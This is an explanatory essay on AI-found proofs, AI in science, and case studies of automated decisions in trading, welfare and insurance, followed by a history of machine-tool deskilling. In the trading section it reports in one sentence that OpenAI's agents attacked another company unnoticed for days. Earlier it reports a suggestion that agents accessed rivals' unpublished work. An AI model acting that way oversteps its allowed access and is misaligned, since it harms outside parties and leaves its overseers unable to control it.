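| Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force | 20 November | No outside group has reported checking it, and the authors had yet to release a numerical certificate it relies on |

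Hardly anybody had doubted the hypothesis, so the certificate was only part of what mathematicians wanted. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard told *The New York Times*. Alpöge wrote on 24 November that his code was "full of garbage". He expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler proof.

Such a route may come from a proof written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft of one by Alessandro Maria Masullo. If his proof also holds up, mathematicians could compare how many new results each proof leads to. That would be some evidence about the value of a human author, though from only one pair of proofs.

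The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, mathematicians have generally accepted it and at least two more years have passed, according to IBTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A Lean certificate can help persuade mathematicians to accept a proof, but the prize still depends on their decision.

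### Digesting proofs

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, anticipated much of this in a July 2026 lecture. He divides mathematical problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it and use it in their own work, and putting it in textbooks in its simplest and most general form. When people did all five, progress at one stage usually helped the others, so mathematicians could reward whoever found a proof first and trust that the other stages would follow.

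AI speeds up the first two stages far more than the others, and Tao calls the result "proof indigestion". If machines produce 300 verified proofs a year in some field and its researchers can absorb only 60, a backlog of 1,200 will build up in five years. Doubling the number of readers would reduce that backlog only to 900, while doubling the machines' output instead would raise it to 2,700. The Erdős problems database, a website that collects open problems, already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for.

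Better writing from AI may help readers less than expected. When a human author struggles with a step, the proof usually shows it, for example in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. Tao worries that AI will polish away these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A student might then read the proof quickly and remember little, much like the pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot.

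Tao suggests that mathematicians publish a result only if they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. The rule is attractive because a talk tests understanding directly. An author can copy a certificate, but it is harder to bluff when a specialist asks what happens if one assumption fails. She could prepare her talk with AI, so the questions afterwards probably matter more than the talk.

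Brian Conrad of Stanford University held Alpöge to a stricter standard, calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended the release and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf without claiming to have written it.

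The case for releasing results early is that everyone can use a true result, whether a person or a machine found it, and many published theorems assume the unproven Riemann hypothesis. Understanding can also come much later than the result. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) describes a collection of mathematical recipes that scholars dismissed as incorrect for centuries. Research between 1960 and 1980 showed that they were advanced algorithms, which was possible only because someone had preserved them.

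A proof can be released without being published as a finished paper. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a research group with more AI-generated solutions than it can digest. The group doesn't want to flood the literature with poorly written papers, so it proposes to share the solutions with researchers willing to work through them. Those researchers would find out which ideas are new, credit earlier work, publish what they understand and give talks on it. This would satisfy Tao's rule without keeping anything secret. It would also reward people for explaining the solutions, if universities counted such papers when hiring.

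If few people understand proofs, experts who can explain them could become more valuable, much as Catalini and colleagues expect for people who can check machines' work. OpenAI needed a committee of distinguished physicists, which is a small sign of this. But those physicists learned their subject long before machines could do it, and beginners are in a different position. Many young mathematicians build a reputation by solving problems that are hard enough to attract notice but easy enough to finish, and AI is now good at these. If young mathematicians leave, as others left the study of foliations, explanations may be highly valued because so few people can give them.

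### Who chooses the problems and releases the answers

In all these cases, people decided what the machines worked on. OpenAI acknowledges that it took up Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a Millennium Prize problem. It used a model that the public couldn't buy, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of computing at several million dollars, so few mathematics departments could have competed.

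Ordinary research problems cost much less to solve. Tao describes a test called First Proof, in which publicly available AI systems attempted ten new problems in May 2026. Nobody had posted solutions to these problems online. For seven of the ten, expert referees judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Each problem required tens to hundreds of dollars of computing. So a mathematician with a modest grant can use AI on problems she chooses, though AI companies have their greatest advantage on the famous problems that bring the most publicity.

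She may still depend on a company that competes with her. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used several firms' models, including OpenAI's. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have gained access to that work and benefited from it. The two sides gave different accounts, and the magazine could not establish what had happened. Suspicion alone could make researchers reluctant to develop an unpublished idea with an AI whose owner might want the same result.

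Companies also influenced when the public learned of a result. Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce his proof, because the company's stock market debut was about to make news. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists complained of "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by creating an independent advisory group of mathematicians, but specified that the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal work. The group had little formal authority as a result, but it could speak publicly, and when OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof stayed secret, it called for immediate release, as *Secret Unified Physics Slop* reports. Within hours of the Lean code's release, other people had also used AI agents to write explanations from it, so there was less to gain by holding back the manuscript.

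Mathematicians had some influence over what OpenAI released, even though they had no machine to match its own and didn't own its results. OpenAI wanted their approval, and they could use Lean to check its claims without its help. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes acceptance of a proof as the only sanction mathematicians can apply without creating a new institution. That sanction works only while the company cares what mathematicians think. A firm that mainly wants to impress investors can get headlines the day it announces a result, weeks before anyone has checked it.

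### Predicting proteins and the weather

A proof checked in Lean covers every case that its statement describes. Biologists and weather forecasters have no equivalent, so they check a machine's answers against measurements. They can do this without an explanation of the answers, but only for cases that somebody has measured. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a mistake, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1% on cases like those tested.

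Predicting the structure of proteins is the best-known success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. In a contest held every two years, contestants are given the chains and predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 the program AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, reached a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. The organisers could judge the program without understanding it, because they could compare its predictions with the measured shapes.

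AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without showing how the chain folds into it, and for many purposes that is enough. A chemist can design a drug to fit a predicted pocket in the protein, then make the drug and test it. But DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predicted structures, hundreds of times more than laboratories have measured, so biologists rely on AlphaFold's confidence score for each part of a structure. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with laboratory data and found that some parts were wrong even where the score was very high. They recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses.

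Weather forecasters get their feedback much faster. Conventional forecasts use physical laws, including a form of the Navier–Stokes equations, to calculate how air moves. GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, learned instead from about 40 years of past weather. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Forecasters can compare its predictions with thousands of new measurements every day, so they would soon notice a general decline in its accuracy.

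Forecasters who rely on AI might get no warning of an event that has no precedent. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the data used to train an AI weather model. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead. It did better when its training data included such storms from other oceans. An explanation is most useful when there is no precedent, because physical laws still apply to storms stronger than any on record, and a forecaster who understands those laws has a reason to distrust a model trained without such storms. Forecasters can keep this safeguard by running a conventional model alongside the AI, as long as somebody pays for it and enough people still know how it works.

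Ownership matters in these fields too. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, Google DeepMind didn't release the code, so outside scientists couldn't fully test the claims or adapt the program. Many protested, and the company released the code that November for non-commercial use. As with Yang–Mills, scientists who couldn't build the program themselves still had some influence over the company because it wanted their recognition.

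### Narrower research and illusions of understanding

AI may also be changing which questions scientists choose to ask. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, in a *Nature* study of about 41 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But research that used AI covered an approximately 5% narrower range of topics. It also led to 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by how often papers that built on the same earlier work cited each other.

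One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws scientists towards the same well-measured questions. Using AI may then help each scientist's career but make science as a whole narrower. Similarly, in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people reduce shared knowledge by using AI advice in ways that are sensible for each of them. However, the scientists who took up AI may already have been more ambitious or better funded, which would exaggerate its apparent benefits to their careers. The narrowing is modest, and most of the data come from before AI agents could run whole projects. A 5% loss of breadth might be worthwhile if the remaining questions get much better answers, but we can't tell whether they do from citations or the spread of topics.

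Two years earlier, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett had warned in *Nature* of three "illusions of understanding". Scientists may believe that they understand something deeply because an AI predicts it well. They may believe that they are exploring every possible explanation when they are exploring only those that AI can test. They may also take an AI for an objective observer, although people designed it and chose its data. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists across whole fields will come to prefer the questions and methods that suit AI, and will then produce more while understanding less.

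The narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured fits the second illusion, but it doesn't show that anyone was deceived. A scientist may know that she is neglecting other questions and still choose the one that will get her a job. Scientists have also long used things they can't fully explain. A biologist may rely on a microscope without knowing much optics, and doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. An illusion requires a false belief about what one understands, and people who regularly test their tools and discuss them with specialists have some protection against such beliefs.

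The mathematicians of 2026 mostly had no such illusion. Alpöge admitted that he didn't fully understand his proof, Maynard that he had learned little from OpenAI's, and the physicists on the Yang–Mills committee said the same about the long manuscript. They knew from their work what following a proof feels like, so they noticed when they weren't following one. The pupils who overestimated how much they had learned from a chatbot lacked that experience. Messeri and Crockett's warning may therefore apply most to beginners and to experts reading outside their field.

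Experts can also be misled if a certificate and an explanation come from the same source. An engineer who sees that Lean has verified a Navier–Stokes result may use an estimate from the accompanying paper without realizing that it needs four extra derivatives, while the version Lean checked needs five.

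## Case reports from economic decisions: trading, welfare and insurance

Economic decisions often leave less time for checking than a theorem does. A computer completes a share trade in a fraction of a second, and a debt notice or a refused insurance claim usually stands unless the person who receives it objects. Official investigators have described in detail how some of these decisions went wrong. The cases differ in how far the machine outperformed people and in who owned it and wrote the rules, so they offer a rough test of which difference predicts a loss of control.

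### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The CFTC, which supervises futures markets, and the SEC, which supervises share markets, investigated. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the fall followed one very large sale in a nervous market. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total.

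The fund used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. The whole sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

The program used heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade at great speed and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Suppose the market trades 30,000 contracts in one minute and the program therefore sells 2,700 in the next. If computers then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the program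 sells 5,400, even though there are no new buyers. The fund's program sped up in this way while the price was falling.

At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets' *Flash Crash* (2011) explains that during such a pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes none of them. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to come back. Prices steadied when trading resumed. The fund's program kept selling for about five more minutes, but by then there were enough buyers that the price rose.

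The pause covered only futures. In the share market, many trading firms' systems had already stopped automatically, as designed, because prices had moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but could follow only a few shares while volume rose nearly tenfold. Many withdrew completely. Each firm that switched off its system regained control of its own risk, but together they left some shares with no serious buyers.

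Orders to sell at any price were then filled by stub quotes, placeholder offers that firms post far from the market price because the rules oblige them to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The programs in the flash crash did roughly what their owners had designed them to do, but Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost control of its own software because of an installation mistake. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the mistake. Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that ran SMARS, but a technician missed one of the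 eight.

That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since. On 1 August, some orders carried a signal meant for the new code. On the eighth server the signal activated Power Peg instead, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the count.

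The server turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

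The program had no better judgement than the people running it. Knight's engineers could surely have understood the fault given an afternoon to study it, but each minute was costing the firm millions. They could have ended the losses without understanding the fault by disconnecting SMARS from the market, but Knight had no procedure specifying when to do so.

### Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits

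A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast, like the five-second pause in 2010. After the flash crash, the SEC introduced such pauses for individual shares in the S&P 500, according to a newspaper account quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). A pre-trade limit works inside a single firm. Software checks each order before it leaves, and refuses it if

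shares held + orders already sent but not yet filled + new order > limit

where each term is a value in dollars. For example, suppose a broker's limit is $10 million, it holds $6 million of shares, and it has $3 million of orders waiting. The software should refuse a new order for $2 million, because the total could reach $11 million. A check that ignored the waiting orders would count only $8 million and let it through.

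Knight's position limits ignored waiting orders and were not connected to the software that sent orders to the market. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million. To enforce it, a person had to watch a screen that didn't display the limit and lagged when trading was busy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a person had about a second to react before the account passed its limit.

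Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits give people control without requiring them to follow individual trades. People decide in advance, taking as much time as they need, how much the firm can afford to risk or how far a price may move before everyone should stop and look. A simple program then enforces that decision at the speed of the market. This avoids part of Bainbridge's problem, that people can't monitor a system that works faster than they do. It suits trading because people can express the danger as a number and a pause of a few seconds does little harm.

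These safeguards still leave several dangers:

- A circuit breaker can't distinguish a mistaken fall from a justified one. In March 2020 American circuit breakers halted all share trading on four separate days, but prices kept falling until late that month because the pandemic was a real threat to companies' profits.
- Errors can be expensive without moving prices very far. Knight traded 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC identified only 37 in which it did most of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.
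- A pre-trade limit protects against one firm's mistakes. The fund in the flash crash meant to sell $4.1 billion of futures, and the damage came from how other traders' programs reacted to the sale.
- Somebody has to install the limit properly. The SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have such controls for about a year when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, without considering whether SMARS might malfunction.

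Knight had also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't review its controls against erroneous orders more broadly. After the larger accident, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

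Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that anyone could check. It compared tax records with welfare records to find people the government might have overpaid. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is roughly A$4,000 a person.

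Unemployment benefit in Australia depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only her total earnings over a longer period, such as a year. Robodebt therefore assumed that she had earned the same amount in every fortnight of that period.

Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of the tax year. She earns nothing and claims benefit for 13 fortnights, then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. In this simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

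| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid each fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The method therefore treats wages from her new job as money she had while she was unemployed. It would have been accurate if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but people on unemployment benefit are especially likely to have irregular earnings. She could use old payslips or bank records to show that the figure was wrong, but if she couldn't produce them, it could stand.

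Many people pointed out the error. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal ministers approved in 2015 nevertheless stated that the scheme needed no new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm advised the department that the method was unlawful. The department left that advice in draft and continued with the scheme.

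Objections from outside government did no better. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the country's administrative tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases. But these decisions were unpublished, and each settled only its own case. The government didn't appeal, so it avoided a higher-level ruling that would have been public and harder to ignore. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, published a report that recommended improvements but didn't settle whether the scheme was lawful. The government then cited the report to defend the scheme.

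The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined why these checks "did not or could not" stop the scheme. It also looked at the Information Commissioner, who oversees privacy and access to government records. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). It blamed officials who had kept the scheme's legal weakness from coming to light and the agencies that were supposed to check them. The people who understood the error could give advice or correct one debt at a time, but only ministers and senior officials could end the scheme, and they had promised the government savings from it.

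The government gave way only when claimants took it to the Federal Court. In November 2019 it conceded there that one woman's averaged debt was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The settlement included A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, after claimants used evidence from the royal commission to bring a new case. So claimants eventually recovered some control through the courts, but years after the government first took their money.

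### Length-of-stay predictions in American insurance

American insurers say that a doctor makes every final decision to refuse care, but how much the doctor decides is disputed. The cases concern Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each older person they cover, so an insurer keeps more money if its members use less care. Care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after a hospital stay is expensive, and insurers usually require members to get approval for it first.

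UnitedHealthcare, one of the three largest of these insurers, sends much of this work to a sister company, naviHealth. NaviHealth uses an algorithm called nH Predict to predict what care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes one patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. The match is suspicious, but in a single case it could be chance.

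The investigators' firmest findings are about denial rates, because those rates come from the insurers' own data. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Its overall denial rate hardly changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone who looked only at the published overall rate would have missed these increases.

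The investigators didn't establish that an algorithm caused it. They found minutes of a company meeting reporting that tests of a different automated system had led to faster reviews and more refusals. According to the minutes, the extra refusals came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed, so the system may have made some decisions more accurate. The investigators also note that the denial rate for nursing facilities jumped in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. But naviHealth had been doing some work of this kind for the insurer since July 2019, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which weakens the evidence from timing.

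Two other insurers in the investigation show how much an insurer's aims matter. CVS tested a model intended to approve as many hospital and nursing admissions as possible, and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many cases. CVS also gave low priority to a plan to require fewer approvals, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". At Humana, the denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on how to justify refusals. The investigators had no evidence of how far Humana used automation to refuse care, so instructions to human reviewers may have been enough to raise the rate.

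### Targets, doctors and appeals

The most serious allegation about staff is that managers made them follow the algorithm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If the report is right, employees had almost no room to use their own judgement, since the margin on a predicted stay of 16.6 days would be about four hours. But the claim comes from journalists, and the Senate staff relied on their reporting.

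UnitedHealth Group denies that the algorithm replaces doctors and describes it as a support tool. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, she sends the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews it individually. This gives doctors formal authority to refuse care, but like overseers under Article 14 of the European AI Act, they may not have real authority. That depends partly on what the coordinator tells them and what happens to doctors who disagree.

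A lawsuit in Minnesota may provide better evidence. Patients and their families allege that the company broke the terms of its insurance policies by using nH Predict in place of doctors. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but let two continue because the court could resolve them by reading the insurance documents, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The main question is whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions.

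In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting the patients' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The patients had asked for records including employees' pay and disciplinary records, which could show whether the company rewarded people for keeping close to the predictions. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the patients until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. By then no court had decided whether the allegation about nH Predict was true.

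New findings by the health department's inspector general are stronger evidence that many refusals were wrong. A letter from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to UnitedHealthcare summarised them (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). The inspector general examined requests from June 2024 and found that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility refusals that people appealed.

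People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 99.7% reversal rate doesn't mean that 99.7% of all refusals were mistakes. UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9% of these requests, or 129 in every 1,000. If 13 of those 129 patients appealed, the company would reverse nearly all 13 refusals and the other 116 would stand. Some of the 116 patients may have had no good case. Others may have been too ill to appeal or gone home because they couldn't wait. The company saves money on every unchallenged refusal, whether or not it was justified.

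An appeal lets a patient challenge a decision without knowing anything about the algorithm. But it puts the work on someone who has just left hospital, while a circuit breaker halts trading without anyone having to ask. A rule could instead require the insurer to continue coverage until a doctor who doesn't work for it has reviewed the refusal. That would cost money and sometimes pay for unnecessary care, but the patient would no longer have to pay for care or go without it while waiting.

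### Who lost control, and of what

| Case | Capability gap | Who kept control |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Very large in speed; small in judgement | Nobody for several minutes; then the exchange, through its automatic pause |
| Knight Capital | Very large in speed; none in judgement | Nobody for 45 minutes, although Knight owned the system |
| Robodebt | None | Ministers and senior officials, until claimants won in court |
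| UnitedHealthcare | Nobody has measured it | The insurer; patients who appealed won almost every time |

The capability gap and the power structure predict losses for different people. In trading, the owners lost control because their machines were too fast for them. In welfare and insurance, the owners kept control, and the people who lost had no say in how the system worked. These losses did not require a capability gap. Australian claimants could see exactly what was wrong with their debts and still couldn't stop the government from collecting the money.

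The trading cases also show that a gap doesn't have to mean losing control. One of Knight's trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. This group's computers were far faster than its staff too, but it had decided in advance when they should stop. Rules and preparation therefore mattered even where the gap was largest, and ownership without them was a poor safeguard. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI owned its AI agents but found out only days later that they had attacked another company.

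Trading firms' problem was mainly speed, and a machine with better judgement than people would be harder to limit. A broker can set the most it is willing to lose without knowing how its software picks shares, but a finance minister who relies on a machine to design a pension reform can't as easily say in advance which results would count as failure.

### What cases selected for failure can prove

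Investigators wrote about these cases because something had gone badly wrong. Systems that work, such as a welfare program that calculates debts correctly, don't get a royal commission. A feature that appears in every failure may therefore be just as common in systems that don't fail.

Accident reports alone can't show whether brokers with automatic limits on their orders are less likely to have accidents. Suppose a country has 1,000 brokers, ten of them have a serious accident, and nine of those ten had no limit. If 900 of the 1,000 brokers have no limit, the accident rate is 1% both with and without one. If only 100 have no limit, the rate is 9% without a limit and about 0.1% with one. The accident reports would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how many of the other 990 brokers have limits.

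Case reports are much better at disproving general claims, since one clear exception is enough. Knight Capital owned its trading system but lost $460 million before regaining control of it, which disproves the claim that whoever owns a system always controls it. Robodebt disproves the claim that people keep control of decisions about them as long as they understand the method.

Official investigators can also demand emails, minutes and legal advice that most researchers can't see. These records show the order in which people learned of a problem and what they did next. We know from them that Knight's warning emails arrived before the market opened, and that Australian officials had legal advice against averaging before their scheme began. An economist with only prices or debt totals could not have discovered either fact. But investigators know the outcome, and a warning that seems obvious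 afterwards may have been one of hundreds that people received that week.

Routine records could supply the missing comparison. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that the agency that runs Medicare collect denial figures for each type of care, so that it could audit insurers whose denial rates rise sharply. If the agency also recorded which algorithms each insurer used and how reviewers were paid, researchers could compare insurers whose denial rates rose with those whose rates didn't. Financial regulators could ask brokers how often their limits block an order and how many of the blocked orders were mistakes.

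## The same machines under different owners and rules

Since the 1970s, researchers have compared factories that use the same machine but differ in their owners, training or union strength, to see whether workers' skill and control differ too. If operators in one firm program a machine and operators in another only load it, the machine alone can't explain the difference. Much of this research concerns machine tools, which cut metal into parts for products such as aircraft and tractors.

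### Braverman on planning and doing

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, gave this research its main thesis in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). A craftsman decides how to do a job and then does it. Braverman argued that managers use machines to separate the two, so that planners in an office make the decisions and lower-paid workers carry them out. Those workers have little bargaining power because they are easy to replace. In his view the cause was the owners' wish to control labour, so the same machine could have quite different effects in a society where workers had more power.

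Critics replied that Braverman portrayed managers as too united and workers as too passive. Many managers want skilled operators because breakdowns are expensive, and workers often resist or bargain. The other main objection is that work in general did not become less skilled. Naked Capitalism's *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (2019) notes that recent research on rich countries has found more upskilling than deskilling, but suggests that production workers may be an exception, because the skills they learned over years of low-paid apprenticeship may have lost market value.

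Both can be true, because average skill can stay the same while many jobs become less skilled. Suppose a factory employs 100 machinists whose work rates 6 out of 10 for skill. After automation, it employs 60 operators whose work rates 4, and 40 programmers and repairers whose work rates 9. The average is still 6, but most of the jobs are less skilled than before. So the evidence on averages counts against Braverman's claim about work as a whole, but we can learn little from it about what happened to machinists.

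### Two ways to automate a machinist

Noble's history *Forces of Production* (2011; first published in 1984) describes two methods that engineers developed after the Second World War to automate machine tools.

| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| How people make the program | A machinist makes the first part by hand while the machine records its movements | A programmer works from the drawing and specifies every movement in advance |
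| Where they make it | On the shop floor | Usually in an office |
| What the machine can produce | Parts that a machinist could already make | Also shapes too complex for a machinist |
| What the firm needs | A skilled machinist | Trained programmers and, for complex parts, a powerful computer |

Noble compares record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance, and numerical control to a loom that follows a pattern punched into cards.

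Engineers at General Electric (GE) demonstrated record-playback in 1947. It reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch, about as accurately as the copying machines then on sale. But GE sold only one complete system, which soon became a form of numerical control. Meanwhile, the US Air Force paid for work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop numerical control, which was the dominant method by the 1960s.

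In Noble's account, numerical control won because it suited the people who had the power to choose. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts, the engineers at MIT were enthusiastic about computers, and managers wanted to depend less on machinists. GE had just lost a 1946 strike by 15,000 union members at its Schenectady plant, eventually conceding a rise of 18.5 cents an hour. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at GE, recalled that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist". Numerical control moved that control to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?"

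Numerical control also had technical advantages. Record-playback could copy only what a machinist could do, so it could not make parts that required the machine to move on five axes at once. Errors in recording and playback added up. Noble replies that machinists could already do more than 90% of metalworking jobs. Thomas Edwards, the first official the Air Force assigned to monitor the MIT project, argued in 1951 that recording was likely to be much cheaper for machine tools. But nobody developed record-playback far enough to compare the costs in ordinary production.

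Noble's evidence leaves little doubt that some managers cared about control, but it can't show how much this mattered compared with the Air Force's money. Much of it comes from interviews done some thirty years after the events, and Noble intended his book as a contribution to the labour movement. The engineers who built record-playback weren't trying to protect machinists either. They advertised it as a way to reduce the need for machinists, since a firm that made 500 copies of a part would need a skilled one only for the first copy.

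Even so, the choice of method seems to have affected who was in charge. Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied automatic machines in British plants in 1968 and found that machinists kept control of the work, and their old rate of pay, only where the plant used record-playback or another method of programming by hand. His study included just six record-playback machines, and he expected most firms to eventually move the decisions to the planning office.

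### Operators who corrected the tape

Numerical control gave managers less control than they had hoped. A machine followed its punched tape exactly, including the programmer's mistakes. One operator had a two-inch drill seven inches deep in a piece of metal when the tape made the table move sideways. The drill flew fifty feet across the shop and knocked off a helper's hat. The operator decided to learn to read the tapes because another mistake might kill him.

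Other operators taught themselves to edit tapes, although managers often forbade it. A man who installed these machines once watched an operator punch new holes by hand and fill the wrong ones with scraps of paper from the rubbish. Firms including Boeing eventually raised operators' pay or job grade, because an inattentive operator could ruin costly parts and equipment. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, programmers had the formal authority, but operators kept some of the real authority because they were standing next to the machine and could tell when it was about to go wrong.

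### Who wrote the programs

By the mid-1970s a small computer could be attached to each machine tool, so operators could write or change programs at the machine. This gave firms a clearer choice about who should do the programming. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, visited seven small metalworking shops with 10 to 200 employees and three large manufacturers. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984) concludes that the technology did not require any particular way of organising work.

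The owners of the small shops had generally moved planning off the shop floor. They said they couldn't find enough good machinists and wanted more control over production. The most experienced machinists disliked the new work unless they had a part in programming. Yet operators in at least one shop were already writing some programs, and at least one shop gave machinists some training in programming. OTA thought such changes could sometimes raise productivity, but that beyond a certain point they would conflict with how owners wanted to run their businesses.

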